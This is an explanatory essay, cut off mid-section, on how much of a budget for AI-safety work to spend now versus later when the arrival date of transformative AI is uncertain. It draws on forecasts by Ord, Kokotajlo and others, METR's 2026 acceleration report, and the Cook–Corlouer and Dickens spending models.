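# Dividing Effort Between Crisis Response and Long-Term Work When the Arrival Date of Powerful AI Is Unknown

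## What is the problem of planning for AI without knowing when it will arrive?

Researchers, campaigners, companies, governments and donors who want advanced AI to turn out well do not know when it will arrive. Informed guesses range from next year to the end of the century and beyond. The date matters because work takes time to have an effect and resources run out. A research programme that needs a decade does little good if the decisive systems appear in two years. If those systems take twenty years, people who use up their money, health and public trust in a two-year push will lack them later.

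Suppose an institute has a handful of staff and enough savings to pay them for five years. It can spend everything on a one-year emergency campaign of lobbying, advertising and warnings to legislators that disaster is close. Or it can continue a ten-year research programme, which will need new donors once the savings run out halfway through. Only the campaign has a chance of mattering if AI arrives in eighteen months. If AI arrives in 2040, the campaign will have used up the institute's savings and its public warning will look wrong, while the research would have been ready years earlier.

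*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, early 2026) gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and later ones are likely to run into upheaval. A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they assign to the different dates when transformative AI might arrive. In the *short window*, it arrives within about three years, so only fast-acting work can help. A *last-ditch effort* stakes most of one's money, health, reputation or relationships on success within that window, as the institute's campaign would. *Credibility* is the weight an audience gives to a speaker's next warning, based partly on the earlier ones. The campaign uses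 up credibility as well as money, but the accounts record only the money.

### Why a forecast is a spread of dates

Careful forecasters spread their probability for the arrival of powerful AI over many years, and their forecast is that whole spread. The institute therefore can't settle its question by asking an expert for a single year.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038. He gives a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within 3 years and the same chance that it takes more than 100, so his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

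Ord also reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo uses a slightly different milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. He gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than about 25 years away. Both distributions peak in the early years and have a tail that runs on for decades, as one would expect for an event that cannot happen before tomorrow but that an unforeseen obstacle could delay for a very long time.

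Suppose the institute had adopted Kokotajlo's figures at the start of 2026 and planned around one number. If it had chosen the mode, it would have planned to spend everything by the end of 2028. The same figures gave a 73% chance that AI would not have arrived by then, so the institute would probably have closed before the event it exists for. If it had chosen the median, it would have stretched its savings to 2030. That is more sensible, but half the time AI comes later still, and in about a quarter of cases it comes by the end of 2028, with much of the money unspent. If it had planned for the late tail, it would have trained students, built up a research field and kept a reserve for the 2040s. An institute that did only this would have nothing to offer in the 27% of cases where AI arrives by the end of 2028.

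Ord makes the same point by splitting Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms. It implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% in all later terms combined. The next term was the most likely, but anyone who planned as if arrival then were certain would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Planners have to consider every period and weight the good a plan would do in each by that period's probability.

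Some claims about timelines that seem to conflict are compatible. Under Ord's distribution, AI could transform the world within a few years, though ten to twenty years is more likely. Single dates also cause problems beyond planning. Academics who name a year may mean a median, but Ord observes that most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

Ord argues that the spread should be wide because well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must think nearly all of them mistaken. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil gave very different median dates for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, though their distributions overlapped a good deal. Expert disagreement is a poor reason for doubt if one camp forecasts better. A study by the research group Epoch AI and two partners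 partly tests this, scoring 421 people on predictions about 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The respondents as a group were close on most benchmarks, but they guessed $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies when the answer was $30.4 billion, and they overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. One year of results is thin evidence, but it gives neither camp much reason to ignore the other.

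### How forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Forecasts have changed a lot since Ord wrote, and the report that changed them most gives no arrival date. The nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research likely accounts for most of the current acceleration. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence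 in that judgment.

METR measured speed at one company, on tasks with clear success criteria. Outsiders have limited means of checking this measurement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.

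*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the doubling that caused such a reaction is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same hardware, so the growth rates of the two add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate *c*, and multipliers used to grow at rate *m*, then doubling the total rate requires multipliers to grow 2 + *c*/*m* times as fast as before. Cotra estimates this at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

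She next estimates the speed-up in researchers' work. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour, and if the two matter equally, increasing discoveries by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour. That means a 4- to 9-fold speed-up of everything researchers do. Easy discoveries also run out faster at the new pace, so she raises her estimate to roughly 10-fold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic staff report informally. If better models then speed up the researchers further, who build still better models, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends on whether this loop keeps compounding, the question METR felt least sure about.

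Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if it could have the best humans in the world. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, comes later and is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters now think the first milestone will likely come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

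Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even their most aggressive model had given that pace less than a 4% chance for November 2026. They then tried several forecasting methods. Extending Anthropic's own record of how much research work it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. They published in a hurry and call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. Not long before, the group had moved its forecast later. In February it put the likely arrival of artificial general intelligence between 2029 and 2032, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) recounts. An institute that rebuilt its whole plan at each revision would have reversed course twice within a year.

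Other forecasts followed within weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he gave up that view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his odds in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, compared theirs in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought some people were overreacting. Their dates are hard to compare without knowing which event each one refers to.

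| Forecaster | What the forecast is of | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
| The same | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
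| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, 16 November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, if development does not slow |
| The same | AI taking over or disempowering humanity | Nearer 10% than 1% over the next year |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel, 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
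| The same | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in the same interview | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| The same | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Summaries blur the differences between these rows. According to the introduction to the November debate, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, but in the conversation he calls the automation of AI research, an earlier step, slightly more likely than not in 2027. Christiano's estimate is also easily misreported. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover near one half if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His estimate assumes this reckless path and doesn't specify a year.

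Kokotajlo's probability for nearly the same milestone has risen in under a year from 28% by the end of the current presidential term, in January 2029, to more than 50% before 2029. But the November forecasts are not independent. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single source, and Patel's essay also relies on it, so if the report's central estimate is too high, several of these numbers are too high together.

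Erdil doubts the loop, and puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" at 10–20% over the next three years. In that scenario, AIs on a roughly fixed stock of chips improve AI research so efficiently that many years of progress fit into months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the measurements. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter pieces of real research work than the well-known charts imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend in those charts. This evidence is directly relevant to METR's result, which covers well-specified tasks, but doesn't refute it, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do the messy parts.

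A third kind of doubt is about how fast the world will change, even if the technology progresses quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They give no arrival date for any AI system, so someone could agree with them and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The dispute is over whether such a system would remove the delays in laboratories, firms and governments or be slowed by them. If it is slowed by them, useful work will remain possible for years after the milestones in the table have passed.

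### Two ways to get it wrong

A planner can be unprepared when AI comes early. Ord describes a minister who hears that the experts are unsure, picks the most comfortable date in the credible range and carries on. Ord compares the minister to a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and does nothing, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear also leaves a planner unprepared, since it will probably clear only when the events are under way and just the bluntest responses remain. The institute makes this error if it keeps all its staff on the ten-year programme and AI arrives in the second year.

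The opposite error is to run out of resources or credibility before AI arrives. If the institute spends its savings on a year of campaigning and AI comes later, its staff will be exhausted and legislators will remember a disaster that did not happen. The institute will then have no money to act on better information, and fewer people will listen to it. Mowshowitz rejects plans that would take too long if AI arrives in 2027, as well as plans that have no fallback if it doesn't.

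With a fixed budget, guarding against one error usually means more exposure to the other. Christiano's odds are among the most alarming in the table, but they still imply a two-in-three chance that superintelligence won't arrive within a year, by which time the campaigning institute would be broke. Ord's figures put the chance of transformative AI within that year below one in ten. The campaign could still be worthwhile on either estimate, because a law it helped to pass in 2027 could still be in force in 2038, and a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may justify a likely bankruptcy. The institute also has to know how much good its money would do in each case and whether it could rebuild its funds after spending them.

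## How fast should resources be spent when the deadline is unknown?

Economists have long studied a problem similar to the institute's, which is how fast a pensioner with no heirs should spend their savings when they don't know when they will die. The pensioner risks poverty in old age by spending too fast and dying with unused savings by spending too slowly. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, worked out the best spending plan. His result also applies to AI if its arrival takes the place of death and any money unspent by then is too late to help.

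### The hazard rate as a discount rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which someone marks down later benefits. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012) explain in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* that Yaari showed the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance that AI has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Work done in year *t* is in time only if AI has not arrived by then, so its expected value is multiplied by that factor, exactly as it would be under a discount rate of *h*.

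A 20% chance of arrival within five years, which is about Ord's forecast, gives *h* = −ln(0.8)/5, or about 4.5% a year. A 70% chance gives −ln(0.3)/5, or about 24%, and Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year gives 40%. These rates compound continuously, so the chance of arrival within a single year is lower, at 4.4% and 21% for the first two. A result that is ready in ten years has 64% of the value of the same result today if *h* is 4.5%, and 9% if *h* is 24%.

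How much to spend each year also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the hazard is the only reason to hurry. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, the best plan is to spend a share of the remaining money equal to the hazard rate each year, 4.5% or 24%, whatever interest the savings earn. If returns follow a square root, so that four times the money does twice the good, the best share is the interest rate subtracted from twice the hazard rate. With 5% interest, that is about 4% or 43%.

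The institute has five years of savings, so it is on course to spend 20% of them in the first year. That pace would suit someone who puts the chance of AI within five years between 45% and 65%, depending on which curve applies, but it is much too fast for someone who agrees with Ord.

Yaari's plan also works when the hazard changes over time, as it does in real forecasts. If savings earn interest at the owner's original discount rate and returns are logarithmic, yearly spending is proportional to the chance that the event has not happened yet. On Ord's figures, the annual budget would fall to 80% of its starting level after five years and to half by 2038. With square-root returns, it would be proportional to the square of that chance, falling to 64% and 25% at the same dates.

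### A two-period example

The same square appears in an example small enough to solve by hand. A funder has one unit of money to spend over two periods. AI arrives at the end of period one with probability *p*, and otherwise at the end of period two. Savings earn nothing, and returns grow with the square root of spending.

Suppose first that the work lasts, as a proof or a well-drafted law might. Spending in period one, *x*₁, counts no matter when AI arrives, while spending in period two, *x*₂, counts only if AI comes late. If *p* is the probability that AI comes early, the expected good is √*x*₁ + (1 − *p*)√*x*₂. At the best split, moving a penny between periods makes no difference, so *x*₂/*x*₁ = (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.5, the second period gets a quarter as much as the first, so the funder spends 80% of the budget in period one.

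Other work helps only if AI arrives in the same period as the work is done. Checking this year's models for dangerous behaviour is an example if developers build next year's models differently. The expected good is then *p*√*x*₁ + (1 − *p*)√*x*₂, and the best split is *x*₁/*x*₂ = (*p*/(1 − *p*))². If the chance that AI arrives in the first period, *p*, is 0.2, the funder spends about 6% of the budget now.

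| Chance that AI arrives after period one | Spend now if the work lasts | Spend now if the work helps only in its own period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 1% |
| 20% | 61% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 96% | 94% |

A funder who thinks AI will probably come late should save most of the money if it is for short-lived work, but not if it is for lasting work, because early lasting work still counts when AI comes late. The result for short-lived work depends partly on the example, which puts all the remaining probability on period two. If the hazard stayed constant forever, both kinds of work would call for the same schedule, because the chance of arrival in a given year would fall at the same rate as the chance of no arrival so far. The schedules differ when the hazard rises, and then short-lived work should wait for the years when the hazard is high.

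### When it is right to spend everything

No row of the table reaches 100%, because a square root is infinitely steep at zero. The first penny saved for the later period therefore adds more expected good than the last penny spent now, however unlikely the later period is. With lasting work and *p* at 0.5, spending everything now yields 1 unit of good, holding back 1% yields 1.045, and the best plan yields 1.118. With *p* at 0.9, the best plan beats spending everything now by only half a percent, so someone who is nearly sure that AI is close loses little by spending everything now, provided they are right to be nearly sure. If returns diminish only gently, so that the first penny does just slightly more good than the hundredth, spending everything now is the best plan when *p* is high enough.

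The answer changes much more for projects that achieve nothing until they are complete. Suppose a safety technique costs the whole unit of money and lasts once complete. If the funder pays for it now, it is ready whenever AI arrives. If the funder splits the cost over both periods, it is ready only if AI arrives late. Spending the whole unit now is therefore correct at any *p* above zero.

Suppose instead that the technique costs two units and that savings would double by period two. Spending now buys nothing, so the funder should save everything even if *p* is 0.9, and hope for the one case in ten where the savings have time to double. Thresholds favour all-or-nothing plans, but they favour a last-ditch effort only if the funder already has enough money to reach the threshold. An advocate of such an effort has to show both that time is short and that the money is sufficient.

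Usually nobody knows where the threshold lies, so each extra pound slightly raises the chance of having passed it, and the expected benefit again grows gradually with spending.

A planner may also learn more as the date approaches. Huang and colleagues studied this for the pensioner, comparing two people with the same initial odds of survival: one whose hazard rate follows a fixed path, and one who gets news about it and can adjust. The chance to react to news doesn't change spending today if returns are logarithmic, lowers it if returns follow a square root, and raises it if returns diminish faster than a logarithm. The effect was fairly small in their numerical experiments.

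The effect of expecting news about the date is also small in a three-period version of the funder's example, where AI is equally likely to arrive after period two or after period three. A funder who does lasting work should spend 44% of its money in the first period if it will get no further news, and 41% if it will learn the date as soon as that period ends. So the prospect of better forecasts next year gives a funder some reason to hold money back, but not much.

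### Cook and Corlouer's model

In 2022 two researchers put most of these pieces together and attached numbers to them. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides it between research (*x*), influence (*y*) and savings. Research covers technical knowledge and trained people. Influence means some control over how AI is developed, through personal connections or through policy. The model tracks three stocks, and with the standard inputs they change each year as follows:

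Change in money = *r*·*M* − *x* − *y*

Change in research = *x*^0.3 − 0.03·*R*

Change in influence = *c*(*t*)·*y*^0.2·*I*^0.3 − 0.25·*I*

Unspent money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year, roughly the recent growth of the donors' wealth, and falls towards 8.5%. The powers 0.3 and 0.2 give diminishing returns, so doubling research spending produces research only 1.23 times as fast, and doubling influence spending produces influence only 1.15 times as fast. Research loses 3% of its value a year as methods go out of date. Influence loses about half its value every 2.8 years, since access to one company is worth less once another takes the lead. The factor *I*^0.3 makes influence cheaper for those who already have some, for instance through a good reputation. Competition raises the price of influence, which the model represents with *c*(*t*). A dollar in 2022 bought 60% of the influence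 it bought in 2015, and Cook and Corlouer assume that it will eventually buy 2%.

The two stocks combine into *preparedness*, *S* = (*w*·*R*^0.3 + (1 − *w*)·*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3), where *w* is the weight of research. More of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. The probability that things go well if AI arrives at that moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*S* − *S*₀)))

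The curve is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steep around *S*₀, and flat again near certainty. The steepness *k* and the midpoint *S*₀ represent how hard the safety problem is.

The funder wants the highest value of

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*)·*Q*(*t*)·e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

For each possible date, the model multiplies the probability that AI arrives then, *p*(*t*), by the probability of success at that date. It discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, then sums over all dates. A computer searches for the schedule on which the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved add equally to *U*. The search can get stuck on a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

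The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022–2030 as a share of capital. The figures in brackets are the improvement in *U* over spending 4% a year indefinitely.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AI had come in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium (10%) | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
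| Hard (4%) | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The rates for the two hard cases with later dates are rough, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different places. Still, every rate in the table is higher than donors' actual spending rate in 2022, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is due around 2030, but slower spending if it is due later. The S-curve probably explains this. On the flat left side of the curve, the first dollars achieve almost nothing, so a funder with decades ahead does better to save until it can reach the steep part. A funder with eight years ahead doesn't have time to do that. The gain from the fastest spending is also fairly modest. In the hard 2030 case, the funder spends 35% of its capital a year and does only 12% better than under the 4% plan, which is a small absolute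 change when the odds of success are so low.

Cook and Corlouer also found exceptions to the rule that early arrival dates call for fast spending. Saving can be best even if AI will probably come soon, provided that success now is very unlikely, a few decades of work would reach the steep part of the curve, and other risks are low. Fast spending can be best even with a median arrival date of 2050, if research can't replace influence and influence is either getting more expensive or decaying quickly.

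A second version of the model deals with people instead of money. A group has a stock of skills, staff and trust that grows if left alone. It can "crunch" by using up some of that stock on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best rate of crunching is 5–10% of capacity a year, and with later medians it is at most about 3%. The heaviest crunching comes after the most likely arrival year because Cook and Corlouer let capacity grow at up to 40% a year, faster than the probability of arrival falls.

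The model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated them and reports spending as little as five minutes on some. A month after publication, Cook partly addressed this weakness by drawing nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looking for a plan that did well across the draws. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples, and this version allowed some spending after a final warning, which probably lowers the rates. Still, a funder who doubts every input has better reason to use these figures than the 35%.

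The model also has structural limits. It leaves out research by anyone outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer call probably its biggest weakness. If outsiders do a great deal of research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AI, so a campaign for a slowdown has value only if it improves the odds of success when AI arrives. It includes no penalty for acting early and being wrong, such as a loss of credibility. It also has only one funder, so it leaves out how others might change their plans in response.

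### Keeping a reserve for a final warning

The main results assume that AI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the exact arrival date and can spend part of what is left. A six-month warning in which the funder spends 10% of its money raises *U* by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it spends 20% raises *U* by 56%. They chose six months as their standard case based on how far a less careful company might trail a leader that was holding back a dangerous system.

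In the model, the prospect of a warning speeds up spending beforehand. This is likely because money for the last months, like any extra money, brings the steep part of the success curve within reach, which makes earlier work more valuable too. Keeping a reserve therefore doesn't have to mean spending less now.

The size of the gains is less reliable than their direction. Cook and Corlouer assume that money does less for research in a panic, so they lower the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But when the exponents differ, the comparison between early and late spending depends on the unit of money. Counting the same budget in dollars instead of millions of dollars makes late research spending look about thirty times less productive relative to early spending. The results in the main table don't have this problem because they involve no warning.

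Money spent in the last months before powerful AI arrives could achieve a lot or very little. By then it would be clearer what the dangerous systems look like, more people would take the risk seriously, and groups could take steps that would have ruined their reputation earlier. But the useful work might be possible only inside secured laboratories, companies might refuse outside influence, and people who think the world is about to change may not care much about a salary. Money might also be hard to move in time. Cook and Corlouer suppose that a funder could spend only a tenth of its capital in half a year, partly because it would not be sure the alarm was real.

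That last doubt matters most in practice. METR's November report is the closest thing to an alarm so far, but it gives no date. It raised the estimated hazard rate, which is a reason to spend faster but not to spend everything. A funder who wants to act on a final warning needs assets it can sell within weeks, a plan for what to buy, and a view in advance about which evidence would count as that warning.

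### What better forecasts are worth

Cook went on to ask how much a funder gains by getting its timelines right. In Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, the funder hesitates between a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. Moving from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changing the spending plan to match, raises *U* by about 40%. The opposite move raises it by about 20%. (A worked example gives 35% and 20%.)

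These figures suggest that complacency is a worse error than haste. But in discussing the full results, Cook says that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, especially when safety is hard. The two claims are hard to reconcile, so the follow-up is weak evidence about which error is worse.

The paper also finds that a funder gains almost nothing by revising its schedule when its confidence shifts by less than ten percentage points or moves between 40% and 60%. The best schedule for an undecided funder is already a compromise. The institute can therefore ignore most revisions to other people's forecasts and needs a new budget only when its own view changes a lot.

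### Why a rival model gives lower rates

Michael Dickens reached the same qualitative answer, but with much slower spending. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, both the amount of research needed to make AI safe and the date AI arrives are unknown. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend and invest the rest. If they haven't funded enough research by the time AI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, they benefit from the remaining money, with logarithmic returns.

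If the median arrival date for powerful AI is about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Most of the gap between Dickens's 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 35% probably comes from how they value money left over when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, so their funder has no reason to end up with any. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, and there the best plan was to spend far more each decade and, in some conditions, the entire budget at once. Dickens dropped the assumption because a funder who can buy only one thing will obviously buy a lot of it. His current assumption, that leftover money has value, can also be questioned, since nobody knows whether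 money will still matter after AI arrives.

Dickens also applied the model to labour. He supposed that the field had 1% of the workforce it would need, that recruiting and training made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date for powerful AI was 2050. The best plan was to spend all labour on recruiting and training until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. A field that followed this plan literally would have done no research if AI came in 2030. High growth rates produce long delays like this in many such models, and they deserve more suspicion than any other input.

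### How the inputs have changed by late 2026

Nobody should copy a spending rate from 2022. The inputs that matter most have moved, though not all in the same direction.

Forecast arrival dates have moved closer, which calls for faster spending. Cook and Corlouer cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median for artificial general intelligence was then 2040, 18 years away. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, has a copy of the site's page from early 2026 that gives August 2032, about six and a half years away. That is slightly less time than remained until 2030 when Cook and Corlouer made their table, and the rates in its 2030 column run from 25% to 35%. Ord's median of 2038 is twelve years away, which falls between the table's first two columns. The November forecasts also put much more probability on the next two years than the curve Cook and Corlouer fitted to their dates, which starts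 from zero and rises slowly. Cook and Corlouer note that more weight on the first few years would raise the initial rate of crunching.

The money has changed even more. The 2022 estimate of donors' total wealth was $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of publication. A smooth growth rate can't represent a loss like that. Most of the new wealth is in AI companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of the November flotation, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders' pledge covers all causes, but if 15% of it went to AI risk, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for donors in 2022, that would be about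 $17 billion, compared with the $4 billion their model starts with.

In their model, a richer funder spends a larger share of its capital because it can go directly to the steep part of the success curve. Starting with ten times as much money roughly doubles *U*. But the new donors can't spend all their money today, as the model's funder can, because many Anthropic employees are unable to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

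AI shares have also grown unusually fast. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and the company went public at $1.5 trillion. In the two-period example, if savings grow by a factor *G* between the periods, the amount saved divided by the amount spent on lasting work becomes *G*(1 − *p*)². With *p* at 0.5, the best share to spend now falls from 80% to 50% with fourfold growth, 29% with tenfold growth, and 4% with hundredfold growth. In Cook and Corlouer's results, however, slower growth lowered the best spending rate, probably because a funder who expects to be rich later has less need to hold back today. Fast growth may therefore raise or lower the best rate, depending on the shape of the returns.

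In a July 2026 discussion, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue for saving most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself, and spending it during that period, because AI workers could then replace the staff that charities struggle to hire. They expect investments to grow by a factor of 10 to 100, and they do not think the money must be spent before powerful AI arrives. MacAskill worries, however, that large-scale giving may need years of practical learning that no amount of AI labour can shorten.

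Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that everyone else's AI shares will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of all the funding in a field. If the donor instead held AI shares that rose tenfold, they would have $10 billion, but would be competing with a trillion dollars a year from other holders of AI wealth. Their share of the funding would fall from 50% to about 1%, and their impact would fall in proportion if it depends on that share.

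That measure is too harsh, because it implies that a field with a trillion dollars achieves no more than a field with two billion. With square-root returns on the total, the early gift does about 2.6 times as much good as the late one, not fifty times. The chance that AI arrives before the late gift is spent increases the early gift's advantage. The late gift would do more good only if AI workers made each dollar several times more productive by then. MacAskill and Davidson think they will, but nobody has measured this effect.

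Carol N reports that a draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30–50% instead. Ignoring investment growth, MacAskill's figure works out to roughly 1.5% a year and Carol N's to 10–20%. The higher range is close to what Cook and Corlouer found for medium difficulty and a median arrival date between 2030 and 2040, while MacAskill's figure is below even the rate they criticised in 2022. Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quotes under the post, rejects saving outright because by the time the savings were spent, the fight would be lost or money would be plentiful. Carol N suspects that the deeper disagreement is about what the money is for. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money spent late enough to influence which of them happens could still do a great deal. Such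 late spending is less useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction.

Two other inputs have also changed, with less clear effects. Influence over AI companies now costs far more. Cook and Corlouer mentioned $100 million a year as the scale of investment in an AI company to influence its decisions, but that sum buys less than 0.01% of Anthropic at the flotation price. Funders who expect prices to rise have a reason to buy early, but once prices have risen, they have a reason to spend on something else. Research, by contrast, may soon get cheaper as AI does more of it. The 2022 model leaves out this possible fall in cost, which favours delaying work that AI will soon do well.

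The case for waiting is weakest for organisations like the institute. MacAskill and Davidson themselves think it applies much less to small donors, and an organisation that needs its savings for salaries cannot put them into shares for three years without losing its staff. The post *we need unhobbled donors* adds that new donors may not be ready to give before the critical period, so existing donors lose less by giving too early than by giving too late. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, says it wants to spend faster partly because so much new money is on its way. If AI research is automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, shares that cannot be sold until that spring will pay for very little of the work that has to be finished beforehand.

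## Does effort do more good if AI arrives early?

In the two-period example, a lasting piece of work did the same good whenever AI arrived, as long as it was ready in time. The value of real work often depends on the arrival date. A law that binds today's leading American companies would do a lot of good if one of them built transformative AI in 2028, but might do none if a Chinese state project built it in 2045. *Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is. The expected good of preparing for a date is the date's probability multiplied by the leverage at that date. Preparing for a date with a 10% chance is therefore worth as much as preparing for one with a 30% chance if leverage is three times as high at the less likely date.

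Keeping the two numbers separate also makes disagreements over forecasts matter less. A commenter in the online discussion *whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* points out that moving someone's median by two years changes their probability of arrival by any given year by only a few percentage points. The commenter would rather ask which plans would have helped if AI arrived in 2030 than argue over whose median is right.

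### How the product sets priorities

*Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog, shows how much the multiplication can change. It starts with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may differ from the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Some of these decisions come before AI can automate research, and others come afterwards, when people choose what to do with it.

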